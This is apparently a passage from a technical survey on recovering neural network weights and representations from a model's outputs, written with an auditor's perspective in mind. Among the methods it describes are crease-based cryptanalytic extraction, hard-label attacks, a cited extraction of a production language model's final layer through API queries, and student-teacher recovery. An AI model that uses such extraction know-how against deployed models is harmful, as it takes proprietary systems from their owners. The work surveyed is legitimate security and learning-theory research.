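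Next, they check whether the crease continues along that hyperplane far from where they found it. If it does, the crease belongs to a unit in the first hidden layer, because creases from later layers generally bend. The number of creases that don't bend is the width of the first layer, and the equation of each one gives a unit's weights and bias up to scale and sign.

The bends give the weights of the next layer. Consider a second-layer unit that receives input from the first-layer units ReLU(a) and ReLU(b):

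ReLU(2 ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) − 2).

Where a is negative, the crease runs along b = 2. At (0, 2) it meets the crease of ReLU(a) and turns to follow the line 2a + b = 2 down to (1, 0), where it meets the crease of ReLU(b) and turns again to follow a = 1. Both first-layer units are active on the middle piece, so its equation shows that the second-layer unit's two weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. In general, how sharply a crease turns where it crosses an earlier one gives the weight between the two units. The turns also show on which side of its crease each first-layer unit is active, which settles the missing signs. Rolnick and Körding use each recovered layer to work out the next.

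The method requires the creases of connected units to cross, and some don't. For example, if a second-layer unit is always off when a particular first-layer unit is on, a small change to the weight between them doesn't affect the output, so no method could recover that weight from queries.

In experiments, Rolnick and Körding accurately recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, including networks trained on handwritten digits. They also recovered most of the second layer of two-layer networks whose first layer had 10 units. Adding noise to the outputs makes the method fail because it creates apparent changes in slope everywhere.

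### Extracting larger networks

Model extraction is the computer security term for reconstructing a model from its outputs. Some researchers only want a copy that does the same task well, while others want a functionally equivalent copy and usually try to get it by recovering the weights.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* introduced a convenient way to measure a crease. That 2020 paper compares the output at a crease point with the outputs a small step ε to either side:

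[f(x + ε) + f(x − ε) − 2f(x)] / ε.

On a straight piece of the function, this quantity is zero. At the crease in our example, with ε = 0.1, it is (1.6 + 1 − 2)/0.1 = 6, which is the change in slope. In a network with many inputs, stepping along one input at a time gives the relative sizes of the unit's weights. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approach extracted a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters from about 3 million queries in less than an hour.

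Deeper networks are harder to recover because errors in one recovered layer distort the calculations for the next. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) recovered only the signs of the weights in a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units, assuming that their sizes were already known. In practice, the methods for finding the sizes broke down after about three layers. Liu and colleagues found that this happened because the equations for deeper layers often had more than one solution, and because creases from later layers were easy to mistake for those of the layer under study. After correcting for both problems, they used queries alone to recover almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of only eight units each. The reconstruction's outputs were within 0.04% of the original's on 73% of the input space.

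Liu and colleagues assume a fully connected ReLU network of known architecture, which accepts any input and returns its complete raw outputs, computed in 64-bit arithmetic. Other researchers have since dropped the assumption of a known architecture. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, guess the width of each layer and look for signs that the guess is wrong. If the guess is too high, for instance, the weights recovered for the next layer contain a zero for every unit that doesn't exist. Their method recovered the depth, widths and weights of a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 units from about 8 million queries, in 44 minutes. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, did the same for small convolutional networks, in which each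 unit sees only a patch of the image. Both methods still require knowing what family the network belongs to.

The precision requirement is harder to meet. The step ε has to be small enough not to cross any other crease. With a step of 0.0001, the output in our example changes by 0.0006. In the standard 16-bit format, neighboring numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so rounding makes the measurement useless. In 64-bit arithmetic, they are about 0.0000000000000002 apart. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) cites precision as one reason these methods don't work on its test models, which are larger convolutional networks that use 16-bit arithmetic.

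Many services return only the most likely class, which reveals much less than the class scores would. A label from 10 classes carries at most 3.3 bits of information. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) also points out that doubling all the class scores, or adding the same amount to each, changes no label, so some weights stay undetermined however many queries we make. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) still recovered many weights from labels alone. In a network with four hidden layers of 64 units, it recovered the first two layers' weights, up to scale and sign, and those of 26 units in the third. For a larger network, it needed some white-box access.

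Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, show that agreement on labels can be misleading. They reconstructed small networks partly by using access to the originals' internals, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of new inputs. When they stopped using the original's weights in the search for signs, they got more of the signs wrong, but label agreement stayed high.

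Extraction attacks on commercial language models have reached only the last layer, which multiplies a hidden vector by a matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. If the hidden vector has 1,024 coordinates, every list of scores is a combination of the same 1,024 fixed lists, so counting the independent directions in enough outputs reveals the hidden width. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered this matrix, up to symmetries, from two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They also found the hidden width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo. The matrix does not include the attention and feed-forward layers that produce the hidden vector, which are the parts an auditor would most want to see.

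### Finding the teacher inside its students

*Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2024) recovers weights by training student networks. It doesn't depend on creases in the network's function, so it also works for smooth nonlinearities such as tanh, and it can use ordinary images as queries.

Training one student with the teacher's architecture to match the teacher's outputs, then reading off the student's weights, usually fails because the student doesn't reach an exact match. Martinelli and colleagues trained 20 students of the same width as a teacher with four inputs and four hidden units, and none reached zero loss. When the teacher had 16 inputs and four hidden units, 2 of 1,024 same-width students matched it. When the students were eight times as wide, 72 of 128 succeeded, using the same total computation.

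A student with the same width as the teacher can match it only if each student unit aligns with a different teacher unit. Training can get stuck when two student units settle on the same teacher unit while a third settles between two others. Moving one of the duplicates to where it is needed may increase the loss before reducing it, and gradient descent only moves in directions that reduce the loss. In a wider student, another unit is likely to start close enough to fill the gap. A wider student also has many more exact solutions, because it can divide a teacher unit's work among several of its own units in many ways.

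But a wide student that matches the teacher isn't a copy of it. It may contain several clones of one teacher unit, and other student units cancel one another, or add up to a constant or a straight line that the rest of the network corrects for. What makes recovery possible is that, if the match is exact, every teacher unit's incoming weights must appear somewhere in the student, up to sign or scale. Expand-and-Cluster finds them in four steps:

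1. Briefly train students of increasing width, to find a width at which the loss gets close to zero.
2. Train a group of students of that width (10 to 50 in most of the experiments) from different random starting weights, and reduce the loss as far as possible.
3. Pool the students' hidden units and group those with nearly the same incoming weights. Units that copy the teacher recur in most students. Units that cancel have different weights in each student, so they rarely form large groups and can be discarded. Merge each remaining group into one unit, adding up the output weights of any clones.
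4. Train the resulting small network a little further on the teacher's outputs.

For a teacher with several hidden layers, the researchers reconstruct the first layer, freeze it, and train new students to find the next.

The loss has to be close to zero because the guarantee applies only to exact matches. A student with some remaining error can omit a teacher unit that has little effect on the output. Martinelli and colleagues observed that students tend to learn such units last, and that later layers line up with the teacher's only at extremely low losses.

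They tested the method on 150 small artificial teachers that they had designed to be difficult, and recovered 118 of them using students four times as wide. They also applied it to networks trained on images. The table gives some results for teachers with one hidden layer. A cosine distance of 0 is a perfect match.

| Teacher's training images | Nonlinearity | Hidden units | Recovered units ÷ actual units | Average cosine distance |
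|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Softplus + sigmoid | 256 | 1.01 | 0.0002 |
| Digits | tanh | 128 | 1.04 | 0.0001 |
| Digits | ReLU | 64 | 1.12 | 0.0005 |
| Clothing | tanh | 64 | 1.11 | 0.00005 |
| Color photographs | ReLU | 64 | 1.92 | 0.002 |

The recovered weight vectors are nearly correct in every row, but the reconstruction in the last row has almost twice as many units as its teacher. The largest deep teacher in these tests had three hidden layers of 30 units each, and its reconstruction had four extra units in the last layer.

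The digit experiments show how recovery depends on the inputs. The corner pixels are the same in nearly every image, so training leaves the weights attached to them close to their random starting values. The researchers had to leave uninformative pixels like these out of the comparison between students.

### Choosing better queries

The teacher with 512 hidden units that Beiser and colleagues failed to recover from 60,000 digit images was a test of Expand-and-Cluster. Those images produced 600,000 output numbers, more than the teacher's 407,000 parameters, so the failure wasn't a simple shortage of equations. The researchers then tried several ways of expanding the images to 180,000 queries:

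| Queries | Average cosine distance | Worst unit |
|---|---|---|
| Original 60,000 images | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| With random rotations | 0.018 | 0.87 |
| With horizontal and vertical flips | 0.020 | 0.87 |
| With pixel noise between −1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| With biased pixel noise | 0.00000003 | 0.0000003 |

Beiser and colleagues count rotations and flips as failures that bring little or no improvement. The averages suggest a milder result, in which most units were roughly right but at least one was missing. That would still be a serious flaw in an audit, since the missing unit could be the one that matters.

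Biased noise worked far better. The researchers added a random amount between 0 and 1 to each pixel in one set of images and subtracted a random amount in the same range in another. A hidden unit's weights can be recovered only if the queries move its input across the curved part of the nonlinearity, and noise centered on zero largely cancels when a unit adds up 784 pixels. If a unit's weights are all 1, zero-centered noise typically shifts the sum by about 16, while biased noise shifts it by about 392. The advantage is smaller for real units, which have weights of both signs, but the researchers confirmed that biased noise varied the units' inputs more. Recovery failed when they halved or doubled the range of the noise. Doubling it may have failed because large shifts push units onto the straight parts of the nonlinearity, where the output contains little information about where the curve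 lies.

The researchers also tried to recover teachers trained on only 5,000 images, building all their queries from the same images. Without any additions, they could recover teachers with up to 32 hidden units, and with biased noise, up to 256. To recover 512 units, they also had to stitch pieces of different images into new ones. They describe this as recovering networks with up to 100 times more parameters than training data points, although the ratio for the largest teacher they recovered is about 81. The ratio counts the original images, not the 180,000 queries made from them. They also tried 1,024 units but ran out of memory.

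### Why ordinary distillation is different

Developers who distill a model have different aims and usually work under different conditions. They often choose a student that is smaller than the teacher or has a different architecture, so it may be unable to copy every hidden unit. They train it on inputs like those it will process in use, rather than inputs chosen to exercise each of the teacher's units. They also accept some remaining error if the student performs well, whereas Expand-and-Cluster works only when there is almost none.

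The teacher's outputs are often less informative too. A student trained on text written by the teacher receives only the chosen tokens, without the probabilities the teacher assigned. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 16 bits, and the choice of token is partly random.

The successes at recovering weights therefore give an auditor no reason to assume that a distilled student contains its teacher's hidden units, even if the two models' outputs agree closely. The student might have learned something similar, but the auditor would need other evidence for that. If the teacher were a small ReLU network that returned precise outputs for any input, the auditor could reconstruct it directly, without the student.

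## How much data does a student need before it finds the teacher's weights?

The recovery methods in the last section work best with queries chosen to exercise each of the teacher's hidden units. More often, a student has to learn from inputs that weren't chosen this way. Physicists have worked out how many such examples it needs when the teacher's weights and the inputs are both random. In most of the cases they have studied, even an ideal student has no hidden unit that resembles any of the teacher's until the number of examples passes a threshold, though its predictions can be quite accurate before then. Above the threshold, an ideal student's units line up with the teacher's, but ordinary training may take impractically long to produce this match.

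### Overlaps

Statistical physics describes a gas of trillions of molecules by a few averages, such as temperature and pressure. The same approach works for a large random network because chance differences between individual weights average out. In the standard setup, each input coordinate is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the numbers of input coordinates, weights and examples grow toward infinity together.

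The averages that matter here are overlaps. The overlap between a student unit and a teacher unit is the inner product of their incoming weight vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which equals 1 minus the cosine distance in the last section. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The overlap of two random vectors with 200 coordinates typically has an absolute value of about 0.07.

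With Gaussian inputs, the student's error depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the overlaps between them. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2026) gives a formula from which we can calculate the error when the teacher and student are single ReLU units with weight vectors of length 1. The mean squared difference between their outputs is 0.68 at an overlap of 0, 0.39 at an overlap of 0.5, and 0 at an overlap of 1. These values don't depend on the number of inputs to each unit.

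In a larger network, every student unit has an overlap with every teacher unit. But if the units are interchangeable, a few numbers describe a typical student, such as each unit's overlap with its partner in the teacher and its overlap with the other teacher units. Specialization is the stage of learning when individual student units align with individual teacher units.

In 1989, Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida analyzed networks that learn from other networks. Sebastian Seung, Haim Sompolinsky and Naftali Tishby calculated in 1992 how a student's error falls as it sees more examples, and found that in some models the error drops suddenly. In 1995, David Saad and Sara Solla tracked the overlap between the student's weights and the teacher's during training. In their networks, the student's units first became alike, each a blend of the teacher's units, and the error stayed nearly flat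 until they specialized. Sebastian Goldt and colleagues proved in 2019 that equations like Saad and Solla's correctly describe training in large networks that see each example once.

### Squared activations

For some teachers, no amount of data is enough. Take a teacher with two hidden units that square their inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂².

Now rotate both weight vectors by 45 degrees to make a student:

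((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² + ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

Multiplying this out cancels the cross terms and leaves x₁² + x₂². The student computes the same function as the teacher, but each of its units overlaps with both teacher units by about 0.71 in absolute value. Any other angle gives the same function, so the data cannot distinguish the student whose units align with the teacher's from the rest.

The same freedom exists in larger networks. If σ is the square function, the output depends on the incoming weight vectors wᵢ and output weights vᵢ only through the matrix Σ vᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ. A student that learns this matrix exactly makes no errors, even if it hasn't found any of the teacher's weight vectors. Antoine Maillard and colleagues calculated in 2024 how many examples a student needs to learn the matrix.

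With a cubic activation instead of a squared one, the student's weights can no longer be rotated freely without changing its output. If the teacher is x₁³ + x₂³, the student rotated by 45 degrees computes (x₁³ + 3x₁x₂²)/√2. At the input (0, 1), the teacher outputs 1 and the student outputs 0, so a single example is enough to distinguish them. Most activations used in practice, including ReLU and tanh, also have components of degree higher than two.

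Prior knowledge about the weights can also rule out rotated solutions. Suppose the teacher is (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)², and every incoming weight is known to be 1 or −1. Rotating the weights by 45 degrees gives (√2x₁)² + (√2x₂)², which is the same function, but its weights are √2 and 0, so it is ruled out. The only remaining solutions are the teacher's own weights, up to reordering the neurons and flipping the sign of all of a neuron's incoming weights.

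### A wide network with random weights

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, analyzed teachers of the form

y = (1/√k) Σ vᵢσ(wᵢ·x/√d) + noise,

with d inputs and k hidden units. The width k is a fixed multiple of d, and the number of examples is n = αd². Since the network has kd incoming weights, the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights. In most of the experiments k is half of d. With d = 200, for instance, there are 100 hidden units and 20,000 incoming weights, so α = 1 means 40,000 examples, or two per weight.

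Their ideal student knows the teacher's architecture, the noise level and the distribution from which the teacher's weights were drawn. It gives every possible weight setting a probability based on how well that setting explains the examples (the Bayesian posterior), then predicts the probability-weighted average of their outputs. No other student trained on the same data can have a lower average squared error. If this student can't locate the teacher's units from the data, a better training method won't help.

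To see what the student can learn, Barbier and colleagues split the activation into Hermite polynomials. These are a straight line z, a quadratic z² − 1, a cubic z³ − 3z and so on, and for Gaussian inputs they are uncorrelated with one another. Each part of the activation requires the student to know a different combination of the teacher's weights:

| Part of the activation | What the student must learn | Separate numbers when d = 200 |
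|---|---|---|
| Linear | the vector Σ vᵢwᵢ | 200 |
| Quadratic | the matrix Σ vᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ | 20,100 |
| Cubic | the corresponding three-way array | about 1.35 million |

With 40,000 examples, the student has far more data than it needs for the linear part and enough to learn much of the quadratic part. It has too little data to learn each of the cubic part's 1.35 million numbers separately. But those numbers all come from the same 20,000 weights, so a student that finds the weights also gets the cubic part, and every higher part, without more data.

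### Accurate predictions without the teacher's units

Below the threshold, the student learns the linear part exactly and the quadratic part approximately, and everything else acts as noise. Its overlap with each teacher unit shrinks toward zero as the network grows. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase because the error depends only on the mean and variance of the distribution of the teacher's incoming weights. Their simulations with Gaussian weights and with weights of ±1 fit the same theory.

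One test used a ReLU teacher with equal output weights and α = 1, and started the student at the teacher's own weights. A program then sampled weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability, and the student soon moved away from the teacher. Its agreement with the teacher on all the parts beyond the quadratic fell to zero, while its agreement on the linear part remained nearly perfect. A vast number of settings unrelated to the teacher's weights also explained the data well.

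The student's predictions in this phase can be good. For a ReLU teacher, we can calculate from the Hermite coefficients that the linear and quadratic parts account for about 97% of the variance of the noise-free output. A student could therefore explain all but about 3% of that variance without any hidden unit like the teacher's. With the activation tanh(2z), which has no quadratic part, the linear part alone accounts for about 84%. The student learns that part almost immediately, and its error then stays at about 16% of the variance until the student specializes.

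If all the output weights are equal, the ideal student's error, leaving out the noise in the labels, is

error = (μ₂²/2)(R_max − R) + Σ_{ℓ≥3} (μ_ℓ²/ℓ!)(1 − Q^ℓ).

Here μ_ℓ is the coefficient of the degree-ℓ Hermite polynomial in the activation's expansion. R measures how well the student's quadratic matrix matches the teacher's, and R_max is its value for a perfect match. Q is the overlap between each student unit and its partner. In the universal phase Q is zero, and the student can reduce the error only by increasing R.

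Since Q appears only as a cube or a higher power, a slight alignment barely reduces the error. An overlap of 0.1 removes a thousandth of the cubic part's error, 0.5 removes an eighth, and 0.9 removes nearly three quarters. This helps explain why units with equal output weights tend to align suddenly and together.

### The strongest units come first

If the teacher's output weights differ, its units do not all specialize at the same point. A unit with a large output weight affects the output more, so the student needs fewer examples to detect it.

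Barbier and colleagues tested this with tanh teachers in which half the units had output weights of ±1.34 and the other half ±0.45. As α increased, the student's units aligned first with the strong half. They aligned with the weak half only at about α = 5, or ten examples per weight, and this second transition hardly changed the error. When the teacher's output weights came from a Gaussian distribution, the student's units aligned with the teacher's one after another, from strongest to weakest. Even with the most data, the student had not recovered the units with output weights near zero. Martinelli and colleagues saw a similar order in their trained students.

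A student can therefore lack all of the teacher's weak units with almost no effect on its error. A unit that matters only on rare inputs could well be missing, because its average effect on the output is small.

In an earlier paper, *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) predicted a single jump from the universal phase to specialization. They located the jump by comparing two formulas, one for each phase, and choosing whichever gave the higher value. The later theory covers both phases with one formula and tracks a separate overlap for each size of output weight.

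### Can training find the specialized solution?

The threshold is the point at which the data contain enough information to find the teacher's units, but a practical method may not be able to find them. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper by the same group, examines whether one can.

They ran the sampling program from two starting points, in conditions where the ideal student specializes. When it started at the teacher's weights, it stayed near them, and its error agreed with the prediction for a specialized student. When it started from random weights, its error fell quickly to the universal phase's level and stopped there. In small networks the program eventually escaped, but the time this took grew exponentially with d, the number of inputs.

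Students trained with the Adam optimizer also got stuck. They had ten examples per weight and almost noise-free labels from teachers with equal output weights. With a ReLU teacher, the student's error leveled off at twice the ideal student's error in the universal phase. The theory predicts this factor of two for a single weight setting drawn at random from the posterior, because the ideal student averages over many such settings. With a tanh teacher, the error leveled off near the ideal student's universal error. In both cases, the number of updates needed to improve further grew exponentially with d.

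Making the student wider reduced its error but did not make it specialize. With a 100-unit ReLU teacher, a 500-unit student trained with Adam had about the same error as an average of five separate networks, or 1.2 times the universal error. The wide student seems to have learned five different approximations of the teacher and averaged them. But Martinelli and colleagues found that wide students did contain their teachers' units. Their teachers were either very small or trained on images, while the teachers here were large and random.

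Another algorithm, GAMP-RIE, reaches the universal error in a time that grows only as a power of d. It estimates the quadratic matrix directly and doesn't look for individual units, so it cannot specialize. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that no method with a reasonable running time can get below the universal error on the hard teachers.

How hard it is to recover a teacher's weights depends on its output weights. The clearest evidence of exponential slowdown comes from teachers whose output weights take only one or a few values. When the output weights were Gaussian, the group's first paper called the evidence inconclusive, and the longer paper reports no sign of hardness for standard algorithms. The output weights of real networks vary continuously, so the hardest cases may not be the most realistic. This evidence is all experimental and comes from networks with at most a few hundred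 inputs. Nobody has proved that specialization must take exponential time here.

### Deeper teachers

A second hidden layer gives the student more ways to match the teacher without finding its weights. Each first-layer unit's activation is partly linear, and through that linear part the two layers' weight matrices act as a single matrix, their product. The student can partly learn this product without learning either factor, just as it can learn a one-layer teacher's quadratic matrix without learning the weight vectors.

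Specialization spreads from the first hidden layer to the second. Barbier and colleagues found this order in simulations of tanh networks with Gaussian output weights, and their equations allow the overlap in the second layer to be above zero only if the overlap in the first layer is. The weights of a second-layer unit determine how it combines the first-layer units, so they are of little use to a student that has not found those units. Each first-layer unit also affects the output almost directly, through the linear part of the second layer's activation, with a strength that varies from unit to unit. The first layer therefore behaves somewhat like the only hidden layer of a network with Gaussian output weights, which is the easier case.

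When the output weights were all equal, the sampling program got stuck in a state where the student's first layer had partly aligned with the teacher's but its second layer had not. A student in this state would share some of the teacher's early features but combine them differently. Adam stopped earlier, at the universal error, with neither layer aligned.

For teachers with three or more hidden layers, the analysis covers only activations with no linear or quadratic part, such as tanh with its linear part subtracted. All the layers begin to specialize at the same threshold, but the overlap is highest in the first layer and decreases with depth. Deeper teachers also require more examples per layer. The supporting simulations use at most 50 inputs because the sampling program failed to move from its starting point in larger three-layer networks.

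### Narrow networks

Much of the older work concerns networks with many hidden units but far more inputs. Researchers often fix all the output weights at the same value, which makes the network a "committee machine". The number of weights is again kd, and the number of examples is proportional to kd. That is far fewer examples than the roughly d²/2 numbers in the quadratic matrix, so the student can't learn the quadratic part separately and has only the linear part until it specializes.

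Afanah and Rosenow calculated the threshold for ReLU committee machines. They describe the randomness in training by a temperature, as in physics, and at zero temperature the student simply minimizes its training error. With β as the inverse of the temperature, the number of examples per weight at which specialization begins is

α_c = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2.

The threshold is about 6.9 at β = 1, 1.2 at β = 10, and 0.57 at zero temperature. Past it, the overlap rises smoothly from zero, in proportion to the square root of the distance from the threshold. With S-shaped activations such as tanh, the overlap jumps instead.

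The Hermite expansion suggests why the activation function affects whether the student aligns with the teacher gradually or in a jump. Fewer weight settings have a given nonzero overlap with the teacher than have zero overlap, which creates a penalty for alignment proportional to the square of the overlap. ReLU's quadratic part produces a benefit that also grows as the square, so with enough data the benefit exceeds the penalty even at a tiny overlap, and the overlap can grow smoothly from zero. An S-shaped activation has no quadratic part, so its benefit starts with the cube of the overlap. This is smaller than the penalty when the overlap is small, so the overlap must either stay at zero or jump to a large value. In the wide networks described earlier, ReLU also loses its smooth start when the output weights are equal, because the student has already learned much of the quadratic part by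 other means.

In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025) also found a smooth transition for ReLU at moderate temperatures, but a sudden one close to zero temperature. Afanah and Rosenow fix the length of each weight vector in their calculation, while Pérez Ortiz and colleagues let the lengths vary and penalize large weights. This difference may explain why the results disagree, but neither paper establishes whether it does.

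The sudden transition starts from what Pérez Ortiz and colleagues call the memorization phase. In this phase, students trained on the same data from different starting weights develop units that overlap with one another's but not with the teacher's, because they have all adapted to the same examples. This overlap could mislead methods such as Expand-and-Cluster, which look for units that recur in many students. A recurring unit is evidence of a teacher unit only if the students also match the teacher very closely on inputs outside the training data.

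The same researchers measured how much data gradient descent needs in practice. Their networks had 5,000 weights (500 inputs and 10 hidden units), and the labels had no noise. According to the theory, 5,000 examples contain enough information for an ideal student to make no errors. Gradient descent needed about 11,500 examples to reach the specialized solution with ReLU and 12,500 with an S-shaped activation. This is roughly twice the theoretical amount, a much smaller obstacle than the exponential waiting times in wide networks.

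Their equations have a specialized solution for squared activations, which seems to contradict the squared-activation example. The explanation is probably that the rotations' share of the freedom in the weights depends on the network's width. Rotating k units among themselves involves about k²/2 free numbers, a negligible fraction of the kd weights when the network is narrow. The calculation can therefore pick out the one rotation that lines up with the teacher with no visible penalty, even though the other rotations fit the data equally well. In a wide network, the rotations make up a substantial share of the freedom, and Barbier and colleagues show that this rules out a specialized solution when the weights are Gaussian.

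### Which of these results are proved?

The rotation example is simple algebra, but most of the thresholds and error curves come from the replica method, which physicists developed for disordered magnets. The method is not a proof, though mathematicians have confirmed many of its results. It estimates the average, over random teachers and data sets, of the logarithm of Z, a sum that measures how well all possible weight settings explain the data. This average is hard to calculate directly, so physicists calculate the average of Zˢ for whole numbers s, which amounts to studying s copies, or replicas, of the student, and then extrapolate the formula to s = 0.

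Barbier and colleagues also assume that the outputs of the teacher and of students drawn from the posterior are jointly Gaussian, and they approximate a complicated distribution over matrices with a simpler one that has the same second moment. The Gaussian assumption held up well in a direct test on networks with 300 inputs, where a standard summary of the joint distribution differed from the prediction by 1.5% on average.

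The first paper on the unified theory says that its formulas are not expected to be exact. The longer paper conjectures that they are exact for one hidden layer if the activation has no quadratic part, and gives a partial proof for a special case. It also expresses confidence in the formulas for three or more layers. The doubtful cases are those that need the matrix approximation, including ReLU with one hidden layer. For squared activations and Gaussian weights, solving the theory's equations numerically can give a positive overlap, which contradicts a theorem. The difference in the maximized quantity is at most about 1%, so numerical error could be responsible.

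Xu and colleagues (2025) proved that theorem for wide networks with squared activations and Gaussian weights. Aubin and colleagues (2018) proved replica formulas for ideal students of narrow networks with certain smooth activations. Afanah and Rosenow's result for ReLU committee machines is a replica calculation. Its central assumption is that all the replicas are statistically alike, and they did not check whether this assumption is stable. The results of Pérez Ortiz and colleagues are also replica calculations, supported by simulations.

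### What random teachers leave out

The assumption of random inputs may not matter much. Barbier and colleagues repeated their experiment with images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 12 by 12 pixels, and the theory predicted the error well except when there were few examples. But a random network still supplied the labels, so the experiment didn't test whether the theory works for a realistic teacher.

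A trained teacher differs from a random one in ways that could make its units either easier or harder to find. In a large random network, the units are unrelated and their weight vectors are nearly perpendicular. Training can produce units that nearly duplicate each other, units that do almost nothing, and groups of units that work together. In *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, Thériault (2026) found that a student in another type of network learns correlated teacher weights in stages, in increasing detail. But a trained teacher reached its weights by gradient descent, so at least one practical route to them exists. No such route is guaranteed for a random teacher, which may partly explain the exponential waiting times.

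The ideal student also has more information than a real one. It has the teacher's architecture, which a distilled student often lacks, and access to the distribution of the teacher's weights.

Random teachers also limit what "the same mechanism" can mean. A random network carries out no algorithm that a person could describe in simpler terms, so overlaps are the natural comparison. A trained network may carry out an algorithm that many different sets of units could implement. A student could then have no overlap with the teacher and still represent the inputs in a similar way or follow the same steps, which overlaps alone would not show.

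## Can equal outputs come from different internal representations?

Equal outputs don't guarantee that a student's hidden activity is similar to its teacher's. Similar activity is possible even when their weights are very different, and it could be enough for an auditor, because many tools for examining networks use activity and not weights. In simple networks, however, we can rearrange the hidden layer almost at will without changing any output. The last hidden layer of a language model is an exception. If two models assign exactly the same probabilities to every token, their activity in that layer is the same up to a linear transformation, under conditions that language models probably meet. When the probabilities are only nearly the same, this guarantee can fail completely.

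### Two layers without a nonlinearity

A linear network has no nonlinear function, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. With weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the hidden activity is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ is a symmetry for any invertible matrix Q. For example, these two networks both output 4x₁ and x₂:

- Network D: h₁ = 2x₁ and h₂ = x₂, with outputs 2h₁ and h₂
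- Network E: h₁ = 2x₁ + 5x₂ and h₂ = x₂, with outputs 2h₁ − 10h₂ and h₂

Here Q has the rows (1, 5) and (0, 1). The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the perpendicular hidden vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1) in D. In E they produce (2, 0) and (5, 1), which are only 11 degrees apart. Someone who saw only the hidden layers would conclude that D represents the two inputs as unrelated and E represents them as nearly the same.

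A representational similarity matrix records this kind of difference by listing the inner product of the hidden activity vectors for every pair of inputs. The inner product of the two vectors is 0 for D and 10 for E. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, computes such a matrix for each of two networks on the same inputs and correlates the entries. It doesn't require pairing up the networks' units, and rotating a hidden layer doesn't change the result because rotation preserves inner products.

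### Four families of solutions

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, described every way in which a two-layer linear network can reach the lowest possible training error, provided that its hidden layer is wide enough. They distinguish four families:

- General linear solutions are all the weight settings with the lowest training error.
- Least-squares solutions are those for which the overall map W₂W₁ also has the smallest possible norm (sum of squared entries). They all compute the same function on all inputs.
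- Minimum representation-norm solutions have the smallest total of squared hidden activity and squared output weights.
- Minimum weight-norm solutions have the smallest total of squared weights in both layers.

General and least-squares solutions can have almost any hidden geometry. The hidden layer only has to keep the information that the output needs, and the output weights can undo whatever else the first layer does. Braun and colleagues illustrated this with a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task perfectly while the items' hidden activity, plotted as points, forms the shape of an elephant. Because least-squares solutions have this freedom too, even a match on all possible inputs doesn't determine the hidden geometry.

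In the two minimum-norm families, the training data fix the hidden activity up to rotation and reflection, so all members of a family have the same similarity matrix. For the hierarchy task, the minimum representation-norm matrix reflects the hierarchy, with larger inner products for items that are closer together in it. The minimum weight-norm matrix reflects both the hierarchy and the similarity between input vectors. Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data determine its similarity matrix, and task-agnostic if the matrix depends on the network's particular weights. If the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), D belongs to both minimum-norm families and E belongs to neither.

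### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

A linear network's error on any input, noisy or not, depends only on the overall function it computes, and D and E compute the same one. Task-specific representations therefore don't help linear networks handle new or noisy inputs, so performance on those inputs would not lead training to favor them.

D and E do respond differently to noise in their weights. If the weight from h₁ to the first output drifts from 2 to 2.1, D's first output on the input (0, 1) stays at 0, because h₁ is 0. In E, h₁ is 5, so the first output rises from 0 to 0.5. E normally gets 0 by subtracting 10 from 10, so a small error in either term remains in the result.

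Braun and colleagues showed that, with suitably scaled noise in the weights, the expected error grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains the training inputs. This is the total that minimum representation-norm solutions minimize, so they are the most robust to weight noise. The total is 10 for D and 135 for E. If every weight receives the same small amount of independent noise, the average squared error is therefore 13.5 times as large in E.

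An artificial network's weights don't usually fluctuate while it runs, but training methods that favor small weights could have a similar effect. Braun and colleagues suggest this may be why separately trained networks often end up with similar representations.

### Hidden units that do nothing

Nonlinear networks have much of the same freedom to vary their internal representations without changing their outputs. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, then altered it so that its hidden activity for 1,024 of the images formed a picture of two elephants. The altered network gave every training image the same label as before, but its class scores may have changed, so this result doesn't show that the whole function was preserved. They also produced a task-agnostic similarity matrix using only changes that preserve the function exactly.

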